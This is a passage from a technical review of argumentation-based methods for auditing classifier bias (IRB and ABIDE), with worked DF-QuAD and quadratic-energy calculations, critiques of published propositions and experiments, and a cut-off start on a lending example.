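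DF-QuAD first combines an argument's attackers and supporters into a balance *x*. Multiply together (1 − strength) for all the attackers, do the same for all the supporters, and subtract the second product from the first:

*x* = Π(1 − attacker) − Π(1 − supporter).

A product with nothing in it counts as 1. The balance is positive when the supporters outweigh the attackers. The rule then moves the argument from its base score *b* towards 1 or 0:

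strength = *b* + (1 − *b*)·*x* if *x* is positive,

strength = *b* − *b*·|*x*| if *x* is negative.

For an argument with base score 0, such as either conclusion in the local graph, the strength is *x* or 0, whichever is larger. "Women are disadvantaged here" has one attacker, at 0.5, and one supporter, at 0.9, so

*x* = (1 − 0.5) − (1 − 0.9) = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

For "women are advantaged here" the two rates change places, *x* is −0.4, and the strength stays at 0.

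The result for "disadvantaged" is the gap between the success rates. Proposition 5 in the paper proves that, under DF-QuAD, the strength of "disadvantaged" is always *r* − *p* or 0, whichever is larger, and the strength of "advantaged" is *p* − *r* or 0. So for a single neighbourhood that nobody has challenged, an auditor could get the same result by subtracting one success rate from the other. The graph becomes useful when someone objects to the neighbourhood, or when two neighbourhoods give conflicting results.

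Propositions 2 to 4 cover other semantics that meet certain conditions. Balance and monotonicity were introduced earlier. Under strict monotonicity, a stronger set of supporters or attackers must also change an argument's strength, unless that strength is already at its limit.

Proposition 2 deals with one neighbourhood. Monotonicity ensures that at least one of the two conclusions ends at 0, so the graph cannot show women as both advantaged and disadvantaged among the same people. Balance ensures that both conclusions end at 0 when success rates are equal, and strict monotonicity ensures that any gap puts the matching conclusion above 0. DF-QuAD does not satisfy strict monotonicity in general, because multiplying can hide differences. Potyka (2018) points out in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems* that once one attacker has a strength of 1, the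 other attackers no longer matter. Differences cannot be hidden in this way when there is only one attacker and one supporter, and Proposition 5 gives the same guarantee directly.

Under Proposition 3, if men do at least as well in one neighbourhood as in another, and women do no better, then "disadvantaged" is at least as strong in the first. The paper adds that under strict monotonicity, if either rate differs, "disadvantaged" is strictly stronger in the first and "advantaged" strictly weaker. This claim is slightly too strong, because if women are behind in both neighbourhoods, "advantaged" is already at 0 in both and cannot fall further. The strict version holds only for a conclusion that is above 0 in at least one of the neighbourhoods.

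This proposition gives no ranking when both rates are higher in one neighbourhood than in the other. A lender might approve 90% of men and 50% of women in one neighbourhood, and 50% of men and 10% of women in another. DF-QuAD gives both cases a strength of 0.4. Someone comparing ratios would call the second case much worse, because men there are five times as likely as women to be approved.

Proposition 4 guarantees that if the two groups swap success rates, "advantaged" and "disadvantaged" swap strengths. Evidence in the group's favour therefore counts as much as evidence against it.

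### Objections to the neighbourhood

The middle layer turns the scheme's critical questions into three arguments, on size, objectivity and diversity. Each attacks both "disadvantaged" and "advantaged", because a poor comparison is weak evidence of either. Nothing attacks or supports these three arguments, so each keeps its base score, which is calculated with a formula.

The size objection *s* fades as the neighbourhood grows. For a neighbourhood of *n* people and a threshold *α*, the formula used in the experiments is

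*s* = max{*α* − *n*, 0} / *α*.

With *α* set to 30, ten people give an objection of 0.67, twenty give 0.33, and thirty or more give none. (The general definition calls for a full 1 when the neighbourhood has a single member, while this formula gives 29/30.)

The diversity objection *d* is strongest when everyone in the neighbourhood belongs to one group. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a population is split. If *w* is the share of the neighbourhood that belongs to the protected group, the entropy is

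*H* = −*w*·log₂ *w* − (1 − *w*)·log₂(1 − *w*),

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when one group is absent. The objection is then

*d* = 1 − min{*H*/*β*, 1},

where *β* is the level of entropy at which the objection disappears. The published formula has "max" in place of "min", which must be a misprint. It would never give a number above 0, whereas the definition requires a full objection of 1 when the entropy is 0.

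If the woman's 100 nearest neighbours had all been women, the men's success rate would be undefined. Whatever number the program used instead, *d* would be 1 and both conclusions would end at 0. An auditor could mistake IRB's empty graph for a finding of no bias, but ABIDE's graph would show a diversity objection at full strength, so the auditor would know that no comparison took place.

Diversity depends only on proportions. When *β* is 1, a neighbourhood that is 20% women gets an objection of strength 0.28, whether it holds 100 people or 10,000. Collecting more data in the same proportions therefore doesn't weaken the objection, and a small minority group will face it in almost every neighbourhood. Ayoobi and colleagues anticipated this and made *β* adjustable, because protected groups are often underrepresented and nobody should expect an even split.

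The value of *β* can decide the outcome. If an employer hired 16 of 80 men and none of 20 women, the gap in hiring rates is 0.2. With *β* at 1, the objection cancels the finding, and DF-QuAD gives "disadvantaged" a strength of 0 even though no woman was hired. With *β* at 0.7, the objection disappears and the strength is 0.2.

A short rearrangement of DF-QuAD explains why. Let *q* stand for (1 − *s*)(1 − *o*)(1 − *d*), where *o* is the objectivity objection, so that *q* is 1 for a neighbourhood beyond reproach and lower for a doubtful one. Then

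strength of "disadvantaged" = max{0, *q*·(1 − *p*) − (1 − *r*)}.

The terms in brackets are the refusal rates of the two groups. The objections reduce only the women's refusal rate, so the finding holds only if *q* is larger than the men's rate divided by the women's. The employer refused 80% of the men and 100% of the women, so *q* had to be above 0.8, but it was 0.72. The same *q* is much less likely to remove the finding when a lender approves nearly all the men, because their refusal rate is close to zero. The rule is therefore likely to give weak results for selective decisions, such as hiring or university admission, even when the gap is real.

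The objectivity objection is meant to stop people from hand-picking their comparisons. Anyone in the sample who lies between two people in the neighbourhood must also be in the neighbourhood. A record *x*₃ lies between *x*₁ and *x*₂ if *x*₃ = *λx*₁ + (1 − *λ*)*x*₂ for some *λ* from 0 to 1. For example, if the neighbourhood includes a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old who are otherwise alike, it must also include any 35-year-old in the sample who matches them in every other way. For unordered categories such as marital status, the two people must have the same value. If the neighbourhood meets this condition, *o* = 0. Otherwise, *o* is a fixed weight *γ*, above 0 and no more than 1, which the user chooses.

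This is a weak defence against cherry-picking. Yes-or-no attributes and unordered categories have no intermediate values, so in a file made up only of these, every selection passes, including one from which the lender has removed most of the approved men. Numerical attributes help only a little, because when records contain several of them, few people fall exactly on the line between two others.

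Ayoobi and colleagues prove that a neighbourhood passes the objectivity test if it contains everyone within a set distance of the person. They say this covers Hamming distance, the count of differing attributes that IRB uses. But the proof holds only for distances that shrink in proportion as two records move closer together, and a count of differences does not do that. Suppose that education and income each have three levels, and the person under review is at the lowest level of both. One neighbour has the highest education and the lowest income, and another has the reverse, so each differs from her in one attribute. Someone at the middle level of both lies exactly between these two neighbours but differs from her in two attributes, so a limit of one difference leaves that person out.

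### Combining several neighbourhoods

A small neighbourhood contains only people very similar to the individual, but few of them, while a large one includes people who are less similar. No single size is obviously right, so ABIDE lets the auditor use several at once. In their experiments, Ayoobi and colleagues combined neighbourhoods of the nearest 50, 100 and 200 people.

Under a second argument scheme, if the group is at a disadvantage in the chosen neighbourhoods, then there is a bias against it. In the graph, every neighbourhood's "disadvantaged" argument supports the bias argument, and every "advantaged" argument attacks it. The bias argument starts at 0. The paper omits critical questions for this scheme for reasons of space, but an auditor ought to ask whether the neighbourhoods are separate pieces of evidence.

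The neighbourhoods are usually not independent, since the 50 nearest people are also among the nearest 100 and 200, but DF-QuAD combines their support as if they were. Three neighbourhoods that each show a gap of 0.2 give the bias argument a strength of 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49, more than twice each gap. The final strength is therefore not a difference in approval rates, although it is calculated from such differences.

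Proposition 6 covers the combined graph under any semantics with balance and monotonicity. The "disadvantaged" arguments dominate the "advantaged" ones if each "advantaged" argument with strength above 0 can be paired with a different "disadvantaged" argument at least as strong. The first half of the proposition states that the bias argument's strength is then at least 0, which is always true because no strength can be below 0. The more informative second half states that if the "advantaged" arguments dominate, the bias argument's strength stays at 0. A finding of bias therefore requires "disadvantaged" arguments that the "advantaged" ones cannot match one for one.

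Often neither side dominates, and then the proposition does not determine the result. Suppose one neighbourhood shows a gap of 0.4 against women and two others show gaps of 0.25 in their favour. DF-QuAD gives 0.75² − 0.6, which is negative, so the bias argument stays at 0. Because DF-QuAD multiplies these values, a single extreme case can also decide the result. If one unchallenged neighbourhood shows complete success for women and complete failure for men, its "advantaged" argument has a strength of 1, the product for the attackers is 0, and the bias argument stays at 0 regardless of any contrary evidence. Such extremes are most likely in tiny neighbourhoods, which is a good reason to keep the size objection in the graph.

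### A worked example

A second neighbourhood for the refused woman contains only the ten nearest people, including her. The lender approved three of the four women and three of the six men. This suggests a bias in favour of women, whereas the 100 nearest people suggest a bias against them. The numbers are invented. Ayoobi and colleagues illustrate their graph with a COMPAS defendant, but their example can't be used for the calculation because its success rates for a neighbourhood of ten, 0.74 and 0.58, are impossible for groups of ten or fewer people.

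Set the size threshold *α* to 30 and the entropy threshold *β* to 1, and assume that both neighbourhoods pass the objectivity test.

| | 100 nearest | 10 nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 10 of 20 | 3 of 4 |
| Men approved | 72 of 80 | 3 of 6 |
| Women's success rate *p* | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Men's success rate *r* | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Size objection *s* | 0 | 20/30 = 0.667 |
| Objectivity objection *o* | 0 | 0 |
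| Share of women *w* | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Entropy *H* | 0.722 | 0.971 |
| Diversity objection *d* | 0.278 | 0.029 |

Leave the objections out at first. By Proposition 5, "disadvantaged" has a strength of 0.4 among the 100, and "advantaged" has a strength of 0.25 among the ten. The other two conclusions are at 0 and have no effect. The bias argument has one active attacker and one active supporter:

*x* = (1 − 0.25) − (1 − 0.4) = 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15.

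Its strength is 0.15. The small neighbourhood has cancelled more than half of the evidence from the large one.

Now add the objections. Among the 100, "disadvantaged" gains one attacker that is above 0, the diversity objection:

*x* = (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.278) − (1 − 0.9) = 0.361 − 0.1 = 0.261.

For "advantaged" in the same neighbourhood, the balance is (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.278) − (1 − 0.5), or −0.428, so its strength is 0.

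Among the ten, "advantaged" faces the men's success rate and two objections:

*x* = (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.667)(1 − 0.029) − (1 − 0.75) = 0.162 − 0.25 = −0.088.

Its strength is 0 as well. "Disadvantaged" comes out at (1 − 0.75)(1 − 0.667)(1 − 0.029) − (1 − 0.5), or −0.419, so it too is at 0, and the small neighbourhood drops out of the debate. The bias argument is left with one supporter and no active attackers:

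*x* = 1 − (1 − 0.261) = 0.261.

The objections raise the finding from 0.15 to 0.26. The diversity objection weakens the case against the lender, but the size objection removes the lender's best evidence, which was the small neighbourhood.

Removing one objection at a time shows how much each contributes. Without the size objection to the ten nearest people, "advantaged" would have a strength of 0.235 in that group, and the bias argument would fall to 0.025. Without the diversity objection to the 100, the bias argument would rise to 0.4. So nearly the whole finding depends on the view that ten people are too few. The exact threshold matters less, because any *α* from 20 to 100 gives the bias argument the same strength of 0.261. At 15 its strength is 0.19, and at 10, where the size objection disappears, it is 0.025.

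Counting the woman as part of her own neighbourhood has a large effect on the result for the small neighbourhood, because her refusal becomes part of the evidence that women do badly. The lender approved the other three women in it and half of the men, so leaving her out would widen the gap in women's favour from 0.25 to 0.5. Among the 100, leaving her out would raise the women's success rate only from 0.50 to 0.53.

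That small neighbourhood may still contain evidence in the lender's favour. If the women most like her all got their loans, the lender may have refused her for a reason specific to her. The graph discards this possibility along with the rest of the small neighbourhood, and an auditor who reads only the final strength will not know about it.

### The same graph under quadratic energy

Ayoobi and colleagues report their experimental results under another semantics, the quadratic energy model, and mention that DF-QuAD gave similar ones. The name comes from Potyka's physical analogy, in which supporters push an argument's strength towards 1, attackers push it towards 0, and a third force, like gravity, pulls it back to its base score. The final strength is the point where these forces balance.

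The energy *E* of an argument is the sum of its supporters' strengths minus the sum of its attackers' strengths. A function *h* then limits the effect:

*h*(*E*) = *E*² / (1 + *E*²) if *E* is positive, and 0 otherwise.

An argument with base score *b* and energy *E* has a final strength of *b* + (1 − *b*)·*h*(*E*) when *E* is positive and *b* − *b*·*h*(−*E*) when *E* is negative. If the base score is 0, the final strength is *h*(*E*).

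The formula that Ayoobi and colleagues print for *h* is *E*/(1 + *E*). It has no squares, so it defines a different semantics from quadratic energy. *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation* (Potyka, 2019) treats the two as members of one family with different exponents, and quadratic energy has exponent 2. Squaring reduces the effect of any energy below 1, and the energy in a local graph never exceeds 1 because it is a difference between two rates. Anyone reproducing the experimental results would have to know which version produced them, and the published code should show this.

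With the squares in place and no objections, the two neighbourhoods give

"disadvantaged" among the 100: *E* = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, strength 0.16/1.16 = 0.138

"advantaged" among the ten: *E* = 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, strength 0.0625/1.0625 = 0.059

bias: *E* = 0.138 − 0.059 = 0.079, strength 0.006.

When the objections are included, the energy of "disadvantaged" among the 100 falls to 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.278, or 0.122, and its strength falls to 0.015. The energy of "advantaged" among the ten is 0.75 − 0.5 − 0.667 − 0.029, which is negative, so its strength is 0. The bias argument then has an energy of 0.015 and a strength of 0.0002.

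| | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Formula without squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No objections: "disadvantaged", 100 nearest | 0.400 | 0.138 | 0.286 |
| No objections: "advantaged", 10 nearest | 0.250 | 0.059 | 0.200 |
| **No objections: bias** | **0.150** | **0.006** | **0.079** |
| With objections: "disadvantaged", 100 nearest | 0.261 | 0.015 | 0.109 |
| With objections: "advantaged", 10 nearest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
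| **With objections: bias** | **0.261** | **0.0002** | **0.098** |

The same 110 entries in the two neighbourhoods, with the same objections, give the bias argument a strength of 0.26 under DF-QuAD and 0.0002 under quadratic energy. The objections strengthen the finding under DF-QuAD but nearly eliminate it under quadratic energy, where the diversity objection is subtracted from the gap and squaring then shrinks the remainder. Apart from the overstatement in Proposition 3, all the semantic properties in Propositions 2 to 4 hold for the local graphs in both cases, so an auditor cannot use the propositions to decide which number to believe.

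Some of this is only a difference of scale. If there were no objections, a lender that approved every man and refused every woman in a single neighbourhood would get a bias strength of 1 under DF-QuAD. Under quadratic energy it would get 0.5 for "disadvantaged" and 0.2 for bias, because the evidence passes through *h* twice. A reader who knows this can allow for it, but the definitions set no strength at which an auditor should conclude that there is bias, and any cut-off has to suit the semantics. With a cut-off of 0.01, a program would report bias in the worked example under DF-QuAD but not under quadratic energy, whether or not there were objections. In a single neighbourhood with no objections, the same cut-off under quadratic energy would miss any gap below about 33 percentage points.

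DF-QuAD and quadratic energy can still disagree when the cut-off is set at 0. Suppose that the 100 nearest people include only ten women, and the lender approved five of them and 81 of the 90 men. The success rates are 0.5 and 0.9 as before, but the entropy is lower and the diversity objection rises to 0.53. DF-QuAD gives "disadvantaged" a strength of 0.13. Under quadratic energy the objection is larger than the gap, so the strength is 0. The reverse can also happen. In the earlier case of one gap of 0.4 against women and two gaps of 0.25 in their favour, DF-QuAD gave the bias argument a strength of 0, while quadratic energy gives it 0.0004.

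An auditor can check how much a finding depends on the semantics by running the graph under more than one. QBAF-Py, a Python library for these graphs, includes DF-QuAD and quadratic energy, and can also calculate how much a single argument contributes to the result. It uses neither semantics by default, so the user has to choose one. Whichever one they choose, the report should give the counts, thresholds and objections next to the final strength, so that a lender can dispute the counts of 10 of 20 and 72 of 80, or the claim that ten people are too few. A lender can't respond to a strength of 0.26 without those details.

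## How well have these methods detected bias in experiments?

Researchers can measure how well a method detects bias only when they already know whether bias is present, and they rarely know this for real records. Waller and colleagues ran IRB mostly on ordinary classifiers and checked whether its output fitted known differences between groups, except in one test with a planted attribute. Ayoobi and colleagues compared ABIDE with IRB on three classifiers they had built with known biases, then ran both methods on real records and on a large language model.

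### IRB on census records

For the Adult data, Waller and colleagues dropped incomplete records, which left 45,222 people. They trained a logistic regression model, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of the inputs, on 80% of these people. The model predicted income correctly for 85% of the remaining 9,045. It predicted an income below $50,000 for 7,252 of them, and the test counts these people as refused. IRB compared each refused person with their five nearest neighbours among the 9,045.

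Of the refused people, 70% had only refused neighbours, so IRB gave a reason for the other 2,200 or so. The table shows how often each value of sex and race was among the weakest arguments, meaning it was IRB's reason or one of several tied reasons. The last column is an estimate from the group sizes and does not appear in the paper.

| Value | Among the weakest | Share of all 7,252 refused | Group members earning under $50,000 | Estimated rate among the group's refused |
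|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 595 | 8.2% | 89% | 20% or more |
| Male | 130 | 1.8% | 69% | 2–3% |
| White | 86 | 1.2% | 74% | 1.2–1.4% |
| Black | 245 | 3.4% | 87% | 29% or more |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 64 | 0.9% | 72% | 25% or more |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 28 | 0.4% | 88% | 32% or more |
| Other | 21 | 0.3% | 87% | 30% or more |

Each published percentage is a share of all refused people, not of the refused people in that group. The 3.4% for Black means that 3.4% of all refused people were Black people for whom IRB gave race as a reason. A group that makes up 1% of the refused can therefore never have a share above 1%, even if IRB gives race as the reason for every one of its members.

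The paper does not report how many people were refused in each group, so the rates cannot be calculated exactly, but the group sizes set limits. If the held-back fifth of the data has the same mix of people as the whole, it contains about 846 Black people. The model cannot have refused more than 846 Black people, so IRB gave race as a reason for at least 29% of those refused (245 of 846). About 1,265 people in the held-back data are not White, so between 5,987 and 7,252 of the refused are White, and the rate for White people is between 1.2% and 1.4%.

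Race was a reason for Black people about three times as often as for White people in the raw counts, and at least 20 times as often in the rates. The row for Asians and Pacific Islanders suggests an explanation other than racial bias for the larger gap. People in this group are slightly less likely than White people to earn under $50,000, so a model trained on the data had little basis for predicting lower incomes for them. Yet IRB gave race as a reason for about a quarter of them or more. The four minorities also have similar rates, although their incomes differ.

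These groups are all small. White people make up 86% of the dataset, so a person's approved neighbours are usually White, and they attack race if the person is non-White but not if the person is White. IRB would therefore probably produce a gap of this kind even if the classifier ignored race. The classifier did have race and sex among its inputs, so some of the cases may be real, but these cannot be distinguished from the effect of group size from the counts alone.

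Waller and colleagues take the results as support for the method because they match the data, in which women and most minorities more often have low incomes. This is fairly convincing for sex, since the difference in incomes is large and women make up a third of the dataset. However, men make up 85% of the people who earn more than $50,000, so the approved neighbours of a refused woman will often be men regardless of how the model uses sex.

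IRB gave sex or race as the reason for at most 1,169 of the roughly 2,200 people for whom it gave any reason. For the other 1,000 or so, the reason was another attribute, perhaps education or occupation. The paper does not list these other reasons, although they would help readers judge whether IRB's output is sensible in general.

### IRB on bank customers

The Bank Marketing data records whether a bank's customers took out a term deposit. Waller and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious which outcome is favourable, and treat *not* subscribing as the favourable one. The "refused" people are therefore the 1,253 customers who the model predicted would subscribe. Only 21% of them had no neighbours with the other prediction, compared with 70% in Adult, because most people in this dataset get the favourable label.

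IRB gave the age value "YoungOrOld" (under 25 or over 60) as a reason in 112 cases, and the value for everyone in between in 14. In the data, 36% of the young and old customers subscribed, compared with 11% of the rest. So IRB found a real association, but it is that the model expects young and old customers to buy the product, and it is hard to see who that harms. The test shows whether IRB can detect a pattern in the data, but gives little evidence of whether it can detect unfair treatment.

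Shares can also mislead for marital status. IRB gave "married" as a reason 59 times, "single" 68 times and "divorced" 51 times, and Waller and colleagues see no significant difference. But far fewer customers are divorced than married or single. If the predicted subscribers had the same mix of marital statuses as the actual ones, IRB gave marital status as a reason for about 9% of the married ones, 15% of the single ones and 35% of the divorced ones, so the smallest group again has the highest rate. Divorced people actually subscribed only slightly more often than married people (12% against 10%), and less often than single people.

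The published figures for this data set are also inconsistent. About 1,058 of the 9,042 people in the test set should be actual subscribers, and the model predicted 1,253. If these two groups did not overlap, the model would have made about 2,311 errors, the most possible, so its accuracy should be at least 74%. The paper reports 72%. One of the numbers must be wrong or come from a different run.

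### ABIDE on three classifiers with a known bias

Ayoobi and colleagues wanted cases with a known answer, so they made three biased classifiers for the Adult data:

- The first refuses every woman and approves everyone else.
- The second refuses every Black woman.
- The third starts from an ordinary logistic regression model. Wherever that model shows a gap against women in a woman's neighbourhood, the new classifier refuses her.

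Both methods were scored on a random sample of 1,000 people. Accuracy is the proportion of right answers, precision is the proportion of reported biases that were real, and recall is the proportion of real biases that the method reported. Precision was 1.00 in every test below except that of IRB on the second classifier, where it was 0.

| Classifier | Neighbours | Accuracy, ABIDE | Accuracy, IRB | Recall, ABIDE | Recall, IRB | Seconds, ABIDE | Seconds, IRB |
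|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses women | 50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 3.9 | 28.2 |
| | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.9 | 48.5 |
| | 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.8 | 97.8 |
| Refuses Black women | 50 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| | 100 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.4 | 9.0 |
| | 200 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.4 | 17.4 |
| Locally biased | 50 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 5.0 | 30.7 |
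| | 100 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 5.0 | 49.5 |
| | 200 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 5.1 | 97.2 |

When ABIDE combined the neighbourhoods of 50, 100 and 200 people, it scored 1.00 on every measure for all three classifiers.

The classifier that refuses all women is an easy test because sex alone decides the outcome. In the technical report, the two methods have the same recall on it at each neighbourhood size, rising from 0.87 with ten neighbours to 1.00 with a hundred. Both miss some cases when the neighbourhood is small, probably because some women's nearest neighbours include few or no men.

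ABIDE is clearly faster than IRB because its graph stays the same size as the neighbourhood grows, while IRB's graph gains attribute-value pairs. The difference matters little for a single audit, since IRB checked all 7,252 refused people in the Adult test in under two minutes on a laptop, using five neighbours for each person.

The perfect scores on the locally biased classifier are much less impressive than they look, because that classifier discriminates exactly where a woman's neighbourhood shows a gap in success rates, which is what ABIDE measures. By refusing the women in those neighbourhoods, the classifier also turns a small gap into a large one. With only ten neighbours, ABIDE found every case in this classifier but missed 13% of cases in the far simpler one that refuses all women.

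IRB's low recall on this classifier mostly measures how often it agrees with ABIDE's definition of bias. The original model had presumably already refused some of the affected women, perhaps because of their education, so the added rule did not change their outcome. In such a case, IRB could reasonably give education as the reason, but this would count as a miss if the expected answer was sex. With 30 or more neighbours, every bias against women that IRB reported was correct by ABIDE's definition.

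The choice of neighbourhood size also put IRB at a disadvantage. In the technical report by Ayoobi and colleagues, which gives results for sizes from 10 to 200, IRB's recall on the locally biased classifier peaks at 0.46 with 30 or 40 neighbours and falls to 0.22 with 200. Ayoobi and colleagues used 200 neighbours for IRB in all the tests on real data and in the comparisons that combine several neighbourhoods for ABIDE. Waller and colleagues had used five in their main tests, a size that Ayoobi and colleagues did not include.

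### What IRB's zero means

IRB scored 0 on every measure for the classifier that refuses Black women. It can report sex, race or both for such a person, but never the combination as a unit.

The technical report does not define a correct answer, so it is unclear whether that should score zero. Accuracy includes cases where a method correctly finds no bias, so a program that never reported bias would score 0 only if every person in the test was a victim of it. That would be true of a test limited to refused people, since this classifier refuses only Black women. But then every report of bias would be correct and precision would be 1, whereas ABIDE's precision with ten neighbours was 0.92. The scoring must have involved something more, such as having to name the right group.

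IRB most likely scored zero because it had to name "Black woman" to get any credit. If so, the zero was predictable from the format of its output, without an experiment. IRB would probably have done well if either half of the answer had been accepted, because everyone this classifier approves differs from a Black woman in sex or race. An auditor who saw both attributes tied for last place would have a useful lead.

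ABIDE also had an advantage because it was given Black women as the group to check, while IRB had to search every attribute in the file. The experiment shows that ABIDE can confirm a suspicion about a combination of attributes, but not how an auditor would arrive at that suspicion. A file with many protected attributes has many combinations to try.

### ABIDE on real records and GPT-4o

For the remaining tests, Ayoobi and colleagues trained logistic regression models on COMPAS and Bank Marketing. They also prompted GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, with each person's attributes and asked it to predict the label. The table gives the number of people for whom each method reported a bias.

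| | Logistic regression, ABIDE | Logistic regression, IRB | GPT-4o, ABIDE | GPT-4o, IRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COMPAS** | | | | |
| African-American | 77 | 2 | 129 | 0 |
| Caucasian | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Hispanic | 13 | 26 | 1 | 8 |
| Asian | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Native American | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Other race | 0 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Female | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| **Bank Marketing** | | | | |
| Middle-aged | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
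| Young or old | 78 | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| Married | 4 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Single | 11 | 4 | 18 | 0 |
| Divorced | 10 | 19 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody knows how many of these people the models treated unfairly, so a higher count doesn't show that a method detects bias better. A program that reported bias for everyone would have a higher count than either method. Ayoobi and colleagues acknowledge that, without knowing the true answers, they could only compare counts. They suggest that ABIDE may be more sensitive to biases that IRB overlooks, but the counts are equally consistent with ABIDE raising more false alarms.

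They also point out that the 77 cases agree with earlier findings of bias against African-Americans. This is weak confirmation, because the best-known finding is about how often the COMPAS tool's own scores were wrong for each race. This test compared a newly trained model's favourable predictions, whether or not they were right.

A few individual cases in the technical report are more informative because they give the success rates among the 200 nearest neighbours. Among the neighbours of one African-American with an unfavourable prediction, 47% of African-Americans and 85% of other people got the favourable one. ABIDE reported a bias, but IRB did not. IRB looks for a value that approved neighbours lack, and nearly half of the African-American neighbours were approved, so race was a poor explanation by its standard. A gap of 38 percentage points among similar people still deserves an auditor's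 attention.

For one Hispanic person, IRB reported a bias against Hispanic people even though the favourable rate was 60% for Hispanic neighbours and 34% for everyone else. This may be because refused neighbours can strengthen attacks in IRB's formula, and about two-thirds of the non-Hispanic neighbours were refused. The person might still have been disadvantaged individually, but an auditor would struggle to defend IRB's result given these rates.

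These cases favour ABIDE, but they were judged by ABIDE's own measure. They were also a small random selection and cannot show how often either method goes wrong.

The counts are hard to turn into rates because neither the paper nor the technical report says how many people from each group were in the sample. The Bank Marketing sample was probably limited to people with the unfavourable prediction, since ABIDE reported 78 biased cases, but only about 44 out of 1,000 customers drawn from the whole file would be under 25 or over 60. The favourable rates in the published examples are mostly between 50% and 99%, which suggests that Ayoobi and colleagues, like Waller and colleagues, counted not subscribing as the favourable outcome. If so, the 78 "biased" cases are again people whom the model expected to buy a deposit.

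### How large a gap counts as bias

According to the technical report, the experiments used a threshold *ε* of 0.01, and values of 0.001 and 0.005 gave similar results. The report does not make clear whether the threshold applied to the gap in success rates or to the final strength of the bias argument, and these two readings differ greatly.

A test that flagged bias whenever the protected group's success rate was more than one percentage point below that of other people would often raise false alarms. In a neighbourhood of 200 people, half of them from the protected group, with a true success rate of 80% for everyone, chance alone would put the protected group that far behind about 40% of the time.

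If it applied to the final strength under quadratic energy, with the squares in place, three neighbourhoods with equal gaps and no objections would each need a gap of about 19 points before ABIDE reported bias. The seven cases of reported bias in the technical report have gaps of 17 to 46 points among the 200 nearest people, and ABIDE reported no bias against women in the COMPAS regression model. Both facts suggest the stricter reading, though they don't prove it. If that reading is right, ABIDE could report no bias against a group despite a gap of 10 or 15 points, which most people would want to know about.

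### What the GPT-4o result adds

GPT-4o had no special training on either data set, and Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the results reveal biases in the model itself. The contrast between the two data sets gives this some support. The regression model learned from records in which young and old customers subscribed far more often, and ABIDE reported 78 cases of bias against them. For GPT-4o, the number fell to 14. On COMPAS, the number of cases against African-Americans rose from 77 to 129. ABIDE seems to respond to differences between models and not only to the make-up of the data.

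But both data sets were public long before 2024, and GPT-4o may have learned about them, or about the controversy over COMPAS, from its training data. The comparison also doesn't isolate race, because the 200 nearest people still differ in their criminal records, and GPT-4o may have reacted to those differences. Changing only the race in a prompt and asking again would have been a more direct check. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with newer models, so the figure of 129 is best read as showing that ABIDE can be applied to a language model.

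### Newer work and missing comparisons

The same research community has continued to use argument graphs for this purpose. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to explain why one argument is stronger than another, and illustrates it on a medical decision and on a classifier with a planted racial bias. One version of the method deletes an argument from the graph and measures how much the difference between the two strengths changes.

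The introductory example is a graph that classifies an animal. Under DF-QuAD, "zebra" has a strength of 0.875 and "horse" has 0.5, a difference of 0.375. Without the argument that the animal has stripes, both would have 0.75, so that argument accounts for the whole difference and its score is 0.375.

An auditor could apply the same measure to an ABIDE graph. In the previous section's neighbourhood of 100 people, "disadvantaged" had a strength of 0.261 and "advantaged" had 0. Without the diversity objection, the difference between them would be 0.4, so the objection has a score of −0.139. This score would help a lender or an applicant see which argument to contest, but it doesn't test whether ABIDE's findings are correct. Potyka and Toni, two of the four people who developed the measure, also worked on ABIDE. Yin and colleagues present their bias example as an illustration, not a measurement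 of error rates.

Ayoobi and colleagues compared ABIDE only with IRB, another argumentation-based method, and ABIDE did better. An auditor choosing a tool would also want to know how ABIDE compares with the fairness tests people already use. The simplest comparison would be with the gap in success rates alone. ABIDE starts from that gap, so the experiment would show how many correct answers the rest of the graph adds.

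Neither team tested its method on users, although both present transparency as a main advantage. ABIDE's example of a debate between a person and a program about a COMPAS defendant is easy to follow. Ayoobi and colleagues leave user studies to future work, and Waller and colleagues do the same with explanations in everyday language. A useful study would give some auditors the graph and others only the two success rates and the neighbourhood size, then compare how many mistakes each group caught.

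## What do they add to simpler tests and logical proofs?

Auditors could compare a person with similar people before IRB and ABIDE existed. Several tests do so without a graph of arguments, and logicians can prove that a decision depended on a protected attribute if they have the whole classifier. One small file of decisions is enough to try out these alternatives. Suppose a lender has decided on twelve applicants:

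| Applicants | Job | Income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Temporary | €34,000 | Refused |
| Two other women | Temporary | €33,000 and €35,000 | Refused |
| Two men | Temporary | €30,000 and €38,000 | Approved |
| Beth | Permanent | €28,000 | Refused |
| Two other women | Permanent | €27,000 and €29,000 | Refused |
| Two men | Permanent | €27,000 and €29,000 | Refused |
| Two men | Permanent | €32,000 and €33,000 | Approved |

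The lender approves people who earn at least €30,000 and either have a permanent job or are men. The auditor doesn't know this rule at first. Anna would have got the loan if she had been a man, but Beth would still have been refused because her income is too low. Unless noted otherwise, the distances below use only job and income, and a difference in job type counts as much as the largest income difference in the file, €11,000.

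### Equal numbers from each group

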